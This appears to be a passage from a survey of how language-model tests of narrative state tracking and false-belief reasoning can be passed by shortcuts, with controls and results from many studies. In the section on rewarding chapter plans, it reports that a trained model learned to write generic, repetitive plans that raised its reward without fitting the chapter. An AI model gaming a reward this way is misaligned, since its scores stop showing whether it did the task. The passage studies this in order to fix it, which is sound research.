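A model can also score well because most of the questions are about things that did not change. This was the main issue in a dispute over whether language models keep track of objects. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied two early models, BART and T5. In one task, Alchemy, a text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations, to predict what each beaker held at the end. The probe was right for about 75 per cent of beakers, compared with 62.7 per cent for a rule that always gave the initial contents.

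Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, looked at where the correct answers came from. In 62.7 per cent of cases the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9 per cent the beaker had become empty, which an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" reveals without any need to know what was in it before. That left 12.4 per cent of cases in which the probe had to combine the initial contents with later changes. It was right in 86.8 per cent of the easy cases and 3.1 per cent of the others. The overall score is the weighted average:

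0.876 × 86.8 + 0.124 × 3.1 ≈ 76.4 per cent.

The hard cases contribute less than half a point to this total, so a probe that failed all of them would have scored almost as high.

For a second kind of evidence, Li and colleagues took T5's internal representation of a beaker from a text in which it was drained, and inserted it into the processing of a text in which a different beaker was drained. The model's next instructions were then consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 per cent without the insertion. The model evidently used the inserted information, but draining is one of the easy cases, so the experiment does not show that the model could combine several changes. Kim and Schuster did not claim that it couldn't, and thought the low score might reflect the set-up of the experiment.

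They therefore designed a new test with seven boxes and up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. No operation empties a whole box, because that would make its history irrelevant. The objects are ordinary nouns with no typical box, so general knowledge doesn't help. The model has to name exactly what a box contains. The researchers report results separately for boxes whose contents differ from their initial contents and boxes whose contents are the same. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, scored well on unchanged boxes but failed on the others because it mostly repeated the initial description. One GPT-3.5 model still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box.

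The GPT-3.5 models, which had trained on a lot of computer code, did much better than the GPT-3 models, which had trained mainly on ordinary text. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) followed this up in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* by testing open models on the same box task. They also separated the cases in which no operation affects the box, since a model can answer those by copying.

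But even the boxes had a shortcut. There is only one object of each kind, so once someone removes the jar from Box 2, a model can stop naming jars altogether and always be right. Tang and colleagues wrote three sets of 300 texts in which this rule fails:

| What happens in the text | CodeLlama-13B drops the object wrongly | Llama-3.1-70B drops the object wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is told to remove a hat from a box that doesn't hold it | 84% | 49% |
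| Two boxes each hold a pill, and one pill goes | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The first case is arguably unfair, because the instruction makes no sense and a reader might suspect a mistake. The other two are common in fiction, where a house may contain two letters, or a ring that vanishes in one chapter may turn up in another. The larger model handled the returning object almost perfectly but still often confused two objects with the same name.

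### A test with stronger controls

Drożdż and Heilbron thought the boxes resembled a logic puzzle more than a story. In August 2026 they published a test that uses short scenes of someone tidying a room. In a typical scene, Anna puts a postcard in a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch in the drawer and puts it in the box. The question is where one of the three things ended up.

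The scenes have five levels of complexity, from one object put into one container to four objects and four containers. Longer scenes are also harder because more text may separate the object from the question. To distinguish the effect of this distance from that of complexity, the researchers varied which object they asked about. A model that relied on the most recent sentences would do better on the watch than on the postcard.

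Another control tested whether models were relying on knowledge of where things usually go. In one version, the researchers replaced the names of objects with invented words, so that a wallet became a "gallel". In another, the character put away a volcano, a cathedral or happiness. The models assigned these scenes much lower probabilities than the ordinary ones, by a factor of at least 10^17 for those with invented words. Yet accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the ordinary version in every model family. The definition of tracking requires this stability when only irrelevant wording changes.

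In the explicit form of the test, a model names the container. In the implicit form, the researchers compare the summed log-probabilities of two continuations, for example one in which Dora later takes the photo from the bag, where it is, and one in which she takes it from the drawer. People answered an open question to match the explicit form and chose between two continuations to match the implicit one.

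Forty-eight native English speakers took part, at the first four levels only. They had 40 seconds to read each scene and 15 to answer. Overall, they answered 75.3 per cent of open questions and 79.3 per cent of choice questions correctly. Accuracy fell between the simplest level and the fourth, from 87.2 to 65.0 per cent on open questions and from 89.0 to 76.0 per cent on choice questions. How recently the scene had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the number of things to follow seems to have been the main difficulty.

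The models were Pythia and OLMo 2, two families whose training data are public, and the larger Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters. On the implicit test, Pythia's accuracy rose steadily with size, from 53.5 per cent at 70 million parameters, hardly better than chance, to 89.6 per cent at 12 billion. It reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 were close to perfect at every level of complexity. OLMo 2 also tended to improve with size, though its 32-billion-parameter base model did worse than the 13-billion one.

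Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's scores on explicit questions by as much as 52.4 points but did not improve its implicit scores. In the smallest model, the implicit score fell from 88.5 to 78.0 per cent. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that the base models could already track the objects and that tuning taught them to report the answer. A tester who had used only direct questions would have credited instruction tuning with the tracking ability as well.

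The people in their comparison worked under time pressure, whereas a model has the whole text available while it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and reported that they had no trouble with the boxes themselves when they could reread. So the result shows that models beat hurried readers, which is still notable for a model with 410 million parameters. It also doesn't refute the earlier work on code, because choosing between two continuations is easier than listing everything in a box, and the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 include code.

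The controls also don't cover a shortcut that is visible in the published examples, where a model could pass by preferring containers that have already appeared. In one scene at the simplest level, the only container mentioned is a bag. The photo comes from the bag in the right continuation and from a drawer in the wrong one. Some of the examples at the next three levels have the same weakness. At the fifth level the scenes mention all four containers, so the two large models' near-perfect scores there are stronger evidence of state tracking.

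The test does not cover most of narrative state. Its scenes are a few sentences long, come from templates and concern only locations. Every object's moves are stated explicitly, so a model can find the last sentence that moves the object and read off the container. That would not be enough if Anna put the watch in the box and then carried the box to the attic. Nobody else is in the room, so nobody can have a false belief about the watch, and nothing depends on what anyone has said. The researchers changed the objects' names to see whether answers stayed the same, but they did not use matched pairs in which a single different move should change the answer.

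### Novels that a model already knows

The great advantage of stories generated from templates is that no model has been trained on them. With a published novel, a model may be able to answer from memory. Late in *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr Darcy secretly pays Wickham to marry Elizabeth Bennet's sister Lydia, and for a few chapters Elizabeth believes that her uncle found the money. If a tester stops the text there and asks who Elizabeth thinks paid, a model that has memorized the plot could answer "her uncle" without using the text. It could also answer "Darcy", because it recalls the ending best. Memory can therefore make a model's tracking look better or worse than it is.

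The simplest control is again to remove the passage. If a model given only the question can identify what Elizabeth believes at that point, the item is not evidence of tracking. Failure is less conclusive, because a model that fails without the passage may still succeed with it by recalling the plot rather than tracking it.

Researchers can sometimes check for contamination more directly. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* compared *HellaSwag* questions with similar items in a training set. The questions that a model answered the same way without the context were no more similar to the training items than the other questions were. Many of the unchanged answers were also wrong, which would be unlikely if the model had memorised the correct ones. Flawed distractors were probably the main reason the answers stayed the same, though the auditors could not rule out contamination in models whose training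 data are secret. Contamination is harder to check for with a famous novel, because even if a developer left out the book, the training text would probably still contain summaries, reviews and students' notes about who knew what.

Another common control is to rename the characters, as in STAGE, a set of tests based on film screenplays. This breaks the link between a name and what a model learned about it in training. If Darcy becomes Mr Hale and Wickham becomes Mr Price, a model can no longer rely on how often "Darcy" appeared near "paid Wickham" in its training data. But the events, their order and most of the wording stay the same. The famous opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, contains no character's name, so renaming leaves it unchanged. A model that can identify the book can match the new names to the original characters.

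A drop in accuracy after renaming is also hard to interpret. The model may have relied on memory, or the new names may have introduced mistakes into the text, such as a nickname or a "Mrs" that no longer matches. Unfamiliar words alone probably do not explain the drop, at least in short texts, since Drożdż and Heilbron's invented words made little difference. If accuracy does not drop, the model may have tracked the story or recognised it despite the new names.

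Changing the plot is more informative. The tester could rewrite the chapters so that Elizabeth's uncle actually pays, or so that she learns of Darcy's part a chapter earlier, and check whether the model's answers change to match. A model that relies on memory would keep giving the published version. Researchers have altered well-known false-belief stories in the same way. Altering a novel takes a lot of work, because later chapters and passing remarks may depend on the changed event. Newly written stories don't need to be altered as long as they stay unpublished.

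No single control catches every shortcut, so a convincing test needs several:

| Shortcut | Control that exposes it | Sign that the shortcut works |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the ending whose style sounds right | Give a classifier only the endings | It beats chance, as in Schwartz and colleagues |
| Rule out badly written distractors | Remove the context or replace it with filler | Accuracy stays well above chance |
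| Repeat the initial state | Score changed and unchanged objects separately | Accuracy collapses on changed objects |
| Infer the state from one word, such as "drain" | Use only changes whose result depends on earlier events | Accuracy falls when history matters |
| Treat a removed object as gone everywhere | Include two objects of the same kind, or bring one back | The model omits an object that is still there |
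| Name the latest object or place | Vary which object the question is about | Recently mentioned objects get better scores |
| Rely on where things usually are | Use invented words and improbable objects | Accuracy falls with the unusual objects |
| Prefer places that the story mentions | Mention every place in both continuations earlier in the story | Accuracy falls when all the places are familiar |
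| Recall facts linked to a character's name | Rename the characters consistently | Accuracy falls, though errors in renaming can also cause this |
| Recall the plot of a published book | Ask without the passage, then change the plot | The model answers without the text, or keeps to the published plot |

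## Recognising and predicting the next chapter

*CHAPTERBREAK* (Sun, Thai and Iyyer, 2022) tests whether language models use distant parts of a story. A model is given up to 8,000 tokens of a novel, ending at a chapter break. The researchers then measure the probability it assigns to each of six possible openings for the next chapter, each 128 tokens long. One is the real opening, and the other five come from later chapters of the same book. The model is right if it gives the real opening the highest probability, so chance accuracy is one in six, or about 17 per cent.

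Their example comes from Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, whose hero, Billy Pilgrim, travels involuntarily through time. Near the end of Chapter 3, Billy is on a prisoners' train in wartime Germany. The chapter's last lines move him to 1967, on the night a flying saucer kidnaps him. The next chapter opens with Billy, aged forty-four, unable to sleep on the night of his daughter's wedding. The narrator mentioned about 3,000 words earlier that Billy would be forty-four in 1967. One of the wrong openings describes slow trains that stink of coal smoke, and a model that used only the wartime scene might choose it.

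The test has 241 chapter breaks from books in PG-19, a collection of works published before 1919, and 7,355 from fan fiction posted on Archive of Our Own. The researchers gave all six openings the same chapter number because a model could otherwise have picked out the right one by continuing the numbering. Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, had found that a model could continue the numbering from a heading 2,300 tokens back.

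| Model | Tokens it can read | Perplexity of the real opening, old books | Accuracy, old books | Accuracy, fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Transformer | 8,000 | 76.8 | 25% | 24% |
| Routing Transformer | 8,000 | 72.3 | 22% | 24% |
| BigBird | 4,000 | 56.2 | 27% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | 1,000 | 78.2 | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-3 (200 examples in total) | 2,000 | not given | 36% | 28% |
| SuffixLM | 10,000 | not given | 52% | 41% |

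The first three were the long-range models of the time, and they did little better than chance. SuffixLM is a small model, with 87 million parameters, that the researchers trained specifically to recognise what comes next. It cannot write text. It turns each segment of 128 tokens into a vector (a list of numbers) and predicts the vector of the next segment. If ẑ is the prediction, z⁺ the vector of the real next segment and Z a set containing z⁺ and the vectors of wrong segments, training minimises

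L = −log [exp(ẑ · z⁺) / Σ_{z in Z} exp(ẑ · z)].

The loss is small when the prediction resembles the real segment much more than it resembles the others.

SuffixLM also gained more than the Routing Transformer from a longer passage. On fan fiction, the accuracy of a SuffixLM version with extra training on such stories rose from 31 per cent with 256 tokens of story to 46 per cent with 8,000, while the Routing Transformer gained only about 1.4 points. The distant text evidently contained useful information that the Routing Transformer hardly used. Distant text helped less elsewhere in a story. When the continuation contained a phrase such as "because" or "due to", SuffixLM chose correctly more than 80 per cent of the time with 256 tokens, and more text added about 1.5 points.

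The test is difficult only if the wrong openings come from the same book. When the researchers took them from other books, SuffixLM got almost every item right, presumably because the names and settings gave the answer away. Openings from one book share most of their characters, but a model could still choose correctly without knowing what has happened. Because the wrong openings all come from later in the book, it could pick the opening whose characters and setting most resemble the last few pages, or rule out openings that mention people the story hasn't introduced.

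Sun, Thai and Iyyer also warn that low perplexity does not guarantee high accuracy. In their example, GPT-2 had a higher perplexity than the Routing Transformer but was more accurate on the old books. This is weak evidence, because the lead was one percentage point, or two or three of the 241 items, and BigBird had both the lowest perplexity and the highest accuracy of the long-range models. But the general point holds, because perplexity depends only on the real opening, while accuracy depends on how its probability compares with that of the other five. A model that becomes better at imitating an author's style may assign a higher probability to all six openings, which lowers its perplexity without changing their order.

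### When the story doesn't determine what comes next

Some chapters open in a way that a reader could not identify from anything earlier in the story. Suppose the chapter after Marta's return begins ten years earlier in another town, with a customs officer nobody has mentioned. A reader who had followed every detail about the letter might still choose an opening in which Marta is at home.

Sun, Thai and Iyyer labelled 300 of the fan-fiction chapter breaks and found a new location at 68 per cent of them and a new perspective or main character at 36 per cent. The story continued within about a day at 62 per cent of the breaks and skipped further ahead at 29 per cent. Most of the rest moved to parallel events or a flashback. The researchers conclude that changes of location are especially hard for models, but a new location was slightly less common among the 89 breaks that every model got wrong,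 at 64 per cent, than in the full set. A new perspective or main character was slightly more common among those 89, at 43 per cent, though with so few cases the difference could be chance.

Human scores would show how much a careful reader can work out, but the researchers didn't collect any. They say it would be very hard to ensure that paid participants had read thousands of words properly, and that authors intend some transitions to be unpredictable. They call SuffixLM an upper bound instead, which is misleading, because its result shows only that 52 per cent is attainable on the old books. Good readers might reach 60 per cent or 95. Without human scores, nobody can tell how much of the models' poor performance is due to weak tracking and how much to transitions that are hard to predict.

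Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompts*, reused ChapterBreak in a test of chatbots' memory during long conversations. They call it a known fact that about 60 per cent of the items have no solution, and they selected by hand four items that do. If a perfect reader got the other 40 per cent right and guessed blindly on the rest, the expected score would be

0.40 + 0.60 × 1/6 = 0.50.

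SuffixLM's 52 per cent on the old books would then already be at the ceiling. More likely, many of the "unsolvable" items have no certain answer but still contain clues, such as a name or a style of narration, that favour one opening. In either case, a low score is weak evidence that a model has lost track of the story.

By 2023 a language model had almost matched SuffixLM's 41 per cent on the fan fiction. *Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory* (2023) describes a system that stores a model's internal representations of earlier text and retrieves relevant ones as it reads. With 8,000 tokens of story it scored 40.5 per cent, against 18.4 for the model it was built on and 28.7 for an earlier memory design. Scores for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so ChapterBreak is now mainly of historical interest. A high score today would also be hard to interpret because the books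 and the fan fiction have been online for years and a model may have trained on them.

Forecasts of how a whole story ends have the same limitation as tests of tracking, and Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, put it to use. They treat unpredictability as a measure of a story's tension. After each sentence, from 10 per cent of the way through the story to 99 per cent, a language model writes 100 possible endings. A second model checks whether the events of each one overlap with what really happens in the rest of the story. The score at position i is the share of failed forecasts:

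no-rate(i) = (number of endings that do not match) / 100.

The average over all positions was 0.765 for stories from *The New Yorker* and 0.630 for stories by ten leading language models. The difference was greatest in the last fifth of the story, where the forecasts failed 61 per cent of the time for the magazine's stories and 22 per cent for the models'. If the forecasting model had memorised some of the published stories, their endings would have been easier to predict, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap.

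The same forecaster read both groups of stories, so its failures near the end of a *New Yorker* story don't show that it had lost track of the characters. The author may have left several endings open. Evidence from readers that the method measures tension is still limited. Five expert annotators rated six stories, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the method's scores, but a correlation that high could easily arise by chance with so few stories.

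### Rewarding plans for the next chapter

A chapter can serve as a training signal even when nobody could predict it exactly. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to write a plan for the next chapter of a novel, and rewarded plans that made the real chapter more probable. They used 30 books, averaging 139,000 tokens each, and chose ones published in or after 2024 to reduce the risk of contamination.

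The model doesn't read the whole book. It receives a sketch of the entire plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on three main characters, the full text of the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. After reasoning about this material, it writes its plan. A second copy of the model, which training leaves unchanged, then measures the perplexity (PPL) of the real chapter with and without the plan. If x is the story information, a the plan and y the real chapter, the improvement is

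I(x, y, a) = [1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x)] × 100.

This resembles the PMI correction, with the plan in place of the story. If Δ is the average gain in log-probability per token from adding the plan, then I = 100 × (1 − e^(−Δ)). The reward depends on which range the improvement falls into:

| Improvement in perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
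| 2% or more | 1 |

The thresholds are low because a plan helps little in predicting most of the words in a chapter. Before training, plans from the main seven-billion-parameter model made perplexity slightly worse on average. After training, they improved it by between 0.60 per cent for historical fiction and 1.68 per cent for science fiction. These figures are averages per token, so their effect accumulates over a chapter. A 1 per cent fall in perplexity makes a 2,000-token chapter about 500 million times as probable.

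To test whether the plans also improved the writing, Gurung and Lapata had the unchanged model write chapters from them and asked people who worked in creative writing to compare the chapters. From 20 comparisons for each pair of methods, they estimated that readers would prefer a chapter based on a trained plan to one written without a plan 76.5 per cent of the time. The advantage came mainly from creativity and language. The figure was 52.9 per cent for plot, which included whether events followed logically, and 46.7 per cent for characters, which included their consistency. The method therefore brought little improvement in the qualities closest to narrative state. Readers in early trials almost always preferred the author's real chapter to anything the models wrote.

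The reward is also a poor test of tracking because the model is told much of what will happen. The synopsis might include Marta finding the letter, and the plot sketch covers the end of the book. A plan could earn a reward by elaborating on the synopsis and sketch without using anything from earlier chapters.

In December 2025 a follow-up study, mainly about shortening models' reasoning, reported another weakness. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, found that the reward had led the model to produce repetitive, generic plans. One plan keeps returning to how the chapter ends, and twice mentions that the reader will be eager to know what happens next. Such remarks presumably make almost any chapter of a novel slightly more probable. The researchers therefore subtracted part of the improvement that the same plan brings to a random chapter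 from another book:

R = I(x, y, a) − γ I(x, y′, a),

where y′ is the other chapter and γ is 0.5. Suppose a vague plan improves both chapters by 1 per cent, and a specific plan improves the real chapter by 1 per cent and the other one not at all. The vague plan gets 0.5 and the specific plan gets 1. Training compares several plans for the same chapter, so the vague plan loses out even though its reward is still positive.

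Plans became much more varied with the new reward, and the ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.046 to 0.136. For the same chapter as the vague plan, the new plan has an officer tell Louise, a woman in a holding cell, that someone has accused her of involvement in a disappearance. She replies sarcastically and worries about her brother. The accusation comes from the synopsis, but the plan is at least about this chapter.

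Comparison with another book is a weak test, as SuffixLM's easy success with openings from other books suggests. A plan that mentions Louise and her brother will suit her own book better than another, whichever chapter it is meant for. Gurung and colleagues suggest that comparing chapters within one book might force plans to fit current events, but might also discourage a model from mentioning facts that remain true in both chapters. A matched pair would avoid this problem. The tester could change one earlier event in the story information and check whether the plan changes accordingly.

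### The effect of length

A model that can read a long passage does not necessarily use all of it. Sun, Krishna and colleagues gave the Routing Transformer and the Local Transformer passages of up to 8,000 tokens from old books and measured how well the models predicted a few tokens near the end. Text more than 2,000 tokens back made almost no difference to overall perplexity. The researchers then shuffled the distant words in the Routing Transformer's passages or replaced them with text from another book. As long as the last 2,000 tokens were intact, neither change noticeably raised the model's overall perplexity, and shuffling lowered it slightly.

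Shuffling destroys nearly all information about who did what to whom, so a model that relied on it should have done worse. An average over all tokens could hide an effect on a few important words, and the researchers found some exceptions. The Routing Transformer predicted a word better if it had appeared several thousand tokens earlier, which would help with the name of a character who returns after a long absence. It also used about 5,000 tokens of context in fiction and other continuous books. However, neither model benefited when the researchers placed an exact copy of the target passage more than 2,000 tokens back. More distant text also didn't help the models choose the real next 128 tokens from six passages of the same book.

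Later models can read whole novels at once. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from early 2025 on forty English novels, ten in each of four length ranges. The models had to summarise each novel with one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character and estimate how much time passes in the story. The researchers also asked each model about every chapter separately and combined its answers. They used these combined answers as the reference, instead of human answers, and scored the model's answer for the full novel from 0 to 1 by how closely it agreed with them.

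The scores below are in order of novel length: under 32,000 tokens, 32,000 to 64,000, 64,000 to 128,000, and over 128,000. Three of the models could not process the longest novels.

| Model | Summaries | Characters' locations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80, 0.81, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.17, 0.27, 0.16, 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76, 0.77, 0.74, 0.77 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.07, 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73, 0.75, 0.69, 0.72 | 0.12, 0.14, 0.09, 0.05 |
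| DeepSeek V3 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.69, 0.30 | 0.14, 0.12, 0.08, 0.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.80, 0.73, 0.62 | 0.24, 0.19, 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.72, 0.66, 0.16 | 0.18, 0.25, 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.78, 0.73, 0.62 | 0.25, 0.06, 0.04 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, and Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues repeat this in the version published in March 2026. This conclusion is too strong for summaries, because GPT-4.1 did equally well at every length and Llama 4 Scout's performance was nearly constant. Locations are closer to narrative state, and every model did worse on them in its longest novels than in its shortest.

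The location scores were low even for short novels, though, and the method makes it hard to say why. A model could name the right place for a character and still lose points because its answer for a single chapter was wrong, or score well by making the same mistake both times. The time estimates are even weaker evidence, since the models did about as well when given only a novel's title and author. Without the text, summary scores fell by about a third and location scores almost to zero.

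One comparison in the study isolates the effect of length better. When the researchers asked only about the first part of a novel, such as the first quarter of its chapters, models did better if the researchers removed the rest of the book. The benefit was greatest for the longest novels and the shortest parts. The later chapters may have been especially distracting because they describe later states of the same story. A model asked where Marta is at the end of chapter 5 might give her location in chapter 20.

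Results from June 2026 also suggest that models don't make full use of a long text. Ou and Lapata (2026), in *Storyline Trees*, had Qwen3 models answer questions about novels in their own words, and a stronger model compared the answers with reference answers. In one condition, the model received the novel, cut off if it was too long. In the other, it received an outline of the plotlines and a selection of scenes, and could request more scenes before answering. With the larger model, which has 235 billion parameters, accuracy was higher with the outline on all three sets of questions:

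| Question set | Novel in one piece | Outline and selected scenes |
|---|---|---|
| *DetectiveQA* | 33.7% | 40.3% |
| *NovelQA* | 51.8% | 60.3% |
| *LiteraryQA* | 60.2% | 69.2% |

Part of the difference may come from the cut-off text, and the outline itself helps. But providing more scenes alone did not help the smaller model, which has 30 billion parameters. When Ou and Lapata retrieved scenes by their similarity to the question, without the outline, going from 20 scenes to 200 lowered its accuracy on *DetectiveQA* from 31.4 to 29.2 per cent and barely changed its accuracy on the other two sets. Dividing the books into chapters instead of scenes also lowered accuracy on all three sets, by about 4 to 6 points. Ou and Lapata note that writers often end chapters for reasons of length or pacing, so one chapter may contain several plotlines and another only part of one.

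The outline helped most with questions about setting, plot or a single detail. On *NovelQA*, the researchers compared it with a system in which several copies of the smaller model each read part of the book and exchange information. The two methods scored about the same on questions that require combining several pieces of evidence, at 30.5 and 30.7 per cent. The outline did worse on questions about relationships between characters, at 38.4 per cent against 42.8. Ou and Lapata suggest that these answers depend on subtle evidence in particular scenes. For example, an outline of Marta's story would probably include the stolen letter but leave out the missing good night.

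## Who knows what: false-belief passages

When a model gives a wrong answer about a whole novel, it is hard to tell which detail it lost. Most research on what characters know therefore uses very short stories, in which a single event decides the answer. Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote twelve such scenarios for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022). In one, Sean puts a book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket. Later Anna moves the book to the basket. In half of the versions Sean watches her move it and then goes to the kitchen, and in the other half she moves it while he is in the kitchen. In every version he comes back and wants to read.

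The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to "box", where the book started, and "basket", where it ended up. The researchers varied four things with two values each and used every combination, which gives 16 versions of each scenario and 192 passages in all.

| What varies | The two values | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| What Sean saw | He watches the move, or he is away | Always naming the starting place, or always the real one |
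| The last sentence | "Sean thinks the book is in the", or "Sean goes to get the book from the" | Treating "thinks" as a sign that he is wrong |
| The place mentioned first | Box or basket | Naming the first place in the text |
| The place mentioned last | Box or basket | Naming the latest place in the text |

Each of these shortcuts scores exactly 50 per cent, because every passage in which Sean is away is paired with one in which he watches. Every passage also mentions each place twice, so a model cannot simply choose the one mentioned more often. Sean goes to the kitchen in both versions, so a model cannot infer from his leaving the room that he missed anything.

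The design leaves one shortcut open. Sean "watches" the move only in the versions in which he knows about it, and the move happens "while he is away" only in the others. A model could link these phrases to the two answers without working out anything about Sean in particular.

The main model was a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, which favoured the right place in 74.5 per cent of passages. The researchers also recruited 1,156 people through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each read one passage and typed the missing word, and 82.7 per cent of the answers that counted were right. That figure excludes 513 people who answered wrongly when asked where the object really was at the start and at the end. With them included, and counting only answers that named one of the two places, human accuracy was 73.1 per cent, slightly below GPT-3's. Three quarters of the wrong answers to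 the check questions named neither place, so many of these people had probably not read the passage properly. The 82.7 per cent figure is the better estimate for attentive readers, but it overstates the accuracy of paid participants as a whole.

### Sensitivity and accuracy in 41 models

In February 2026 Trott and colleagues gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched GPT-3's score of 74.5 per cent at less than a tenth of the size. The models averaged 56.4 per cent, not far above chance. Fourteen were sensitive to what the character had seen.

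The researchers counted a language model as sensitive to what the character saw if leaving out that factor made predictions of the model's log-odds significantly worse than predictions from all four factors in the design. A sensitive model can still favour the wrong place, even though its log-odds shift in the right direction, as in the invented example of the desk and the stove. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, one of seven larger models in a supplementary test, was sensitive but chose the right place only 57.8 per cent of the time.

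The other 27 models may still be sensitive to what characters see. Testing 41 models at once requires a stricter threshold, which a weak effect can easily fail to meet. When the researchers analysed all 41 together, the log-odds shifted in the right direction.

Larger models tended to do better, by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But none of the seven larger models, which had up to 72 billion parameters, beat OLMo 2 13B. They scored between 57.8 and 73.4 per cent. Putting the passage to instruction-tuned models as a question raised their average only from 59.4 to 62 per cent and did not help the best ones.

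Trott and colleagues also found that the models' log-odds did not fully account for the human answers. For every model, knowing what the character had seen still improved predictions of what people would say. The researchers infer that people may rely on something besides the statistics of language, though the result concerns only the statistics that these models had learned.

### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

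GPT-3 and most of the open models leaned towards the book's original location after "Sean thinks the book is in the" and towards its actual location after "Sean goes to get the book from the". People did the same. The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range, but what the character saw affected people far more than it affected any model.

Linguists call "think" a non-factive verb because, unlike "know", it does not commit the speaker to the truth of what follows. A narrator who agreed with Sean could have written that he knows where the book is. The word "thinks" hints that Sean may be wrong, even if he watched the book being moved. Trott and colleagues suggest that models can learn this association because "thinks" often introduces something doubtful or false. Word patterns are less help in working out what Sean saw, because that depends on the events of each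 story.

The explanation is plausible, but besides the verb, the two sentences differ in that one reports a thought and the other an action. People in stories usually fetch things from where the things really are, so some of the difference could come from the action sentence making the real place a more likely answer. A tester could separate the two effects by comparing "Sean thinks" with "Sean knows" in the versions where he watched.

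The effect matters for scoring because the classic test asks about a false belief, often using the word "think". A model that has merely learned that "thinks" signals a false belief will do well on this test, and only passages in which the character is right will reveal the problem.

### When the ability appears in training

Rivière and colleagues ran the 192 passages on copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia saved at different points in training. Pythia, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed around chance at every size up to 12 billion parameters. So did the smallest OLMo 2, with one billion parameters, even after 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in the first stage of training. The researchers conclude that a model needs both size and a large amount of text. But their evidence that size alone is not enough comes from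 comparing Pythia with OLMo 2, whose training texts also differ in content, so the amount of text may not be the whole explanation.

Pythia's result is striking because its largest model chose the right container in 89.6 per cent of Drożdż and Heilbron's scenes. The two tests differ in several ways, but the gap suggests that a model can be good at tracking where things are but not where someone believes they are.

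Rivière and colleagues found the same order within OLMo 2 13B. They added sentences about the facts, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the", and the model generally got these right earlier in training and more often than the sentences about beliefs. They also cite a concurrent study of OLMo 2 by Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, in which grammatical ability appeared much earlier than success with false beliefs. Success with facts before beliefs is what one would expect if tracking beliefs builds on tracking facts, but it is weak evidence for this, because a harder task would come later in any case.

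Overall accuracy hides large differences between the types of passage. These are OLMo 2 13B's scores, averaged over the first stage of training:

| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
| David was away | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| David watched the move | 50.3% | 78.1% |

A test using only passages like those in the top left cell would have made the model look better than it was. The top right cell is the most demanding, since the model has no cue from "thinks" and must favour the place where the wine used to be. Accuracy in that cell rose suddenly near the end of the first training stage, at about the same time as it fell for "thinks" sentences in passages where David had watched the wine being moved. Both changes reflect a higher probability for the starting place, so part of the apparent progress may have been a new general preference for it.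 Later instruction tuning raised the top right score further but did not remove the effect of "thinks".

### The character who moved the object

The strongest check in the study changes only the name in the last sentence. David stores the wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage then ends with "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moved the wine herself, so the right word is "fridge" whether or not David watched.

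OLMo 2 13B favoured the starting place when the sentence said what Marta "thinks". Its answers about her also depended on what David knew, shifting towards the garage if he had been away. In the researchers' analysis, David's knowledge changed the log-odds for Marta by 1.35, multiplying the ratio between the two probabilities by about 2.5. Whether the sentence said what Marta "thinks" or described an action changed the log-odds by 3.19, a factor of about 9.

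The original passages test whether a model changes its answer when it should, and the sentences about Marta test whether it keeps the same answer when it should. A model that answered with the starting place whenever a passage contained "while David is gone", no matter whom the question was about, would pass the first test and fail the second. This may explain some of OLMo's success with David.

It doesn't follow that all of it did. Let shift(X) be the log-odds of the starting place for character X when David was away, minus the log-odds when he watched. A tester could then calculate

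shift(David) − shift(Marta).

If the result is clearly above zero, the model connects the missed event with David more than with Marta, even if imperfectly. A result near zero would mean that the model responds to the event without connecting it with anyone.

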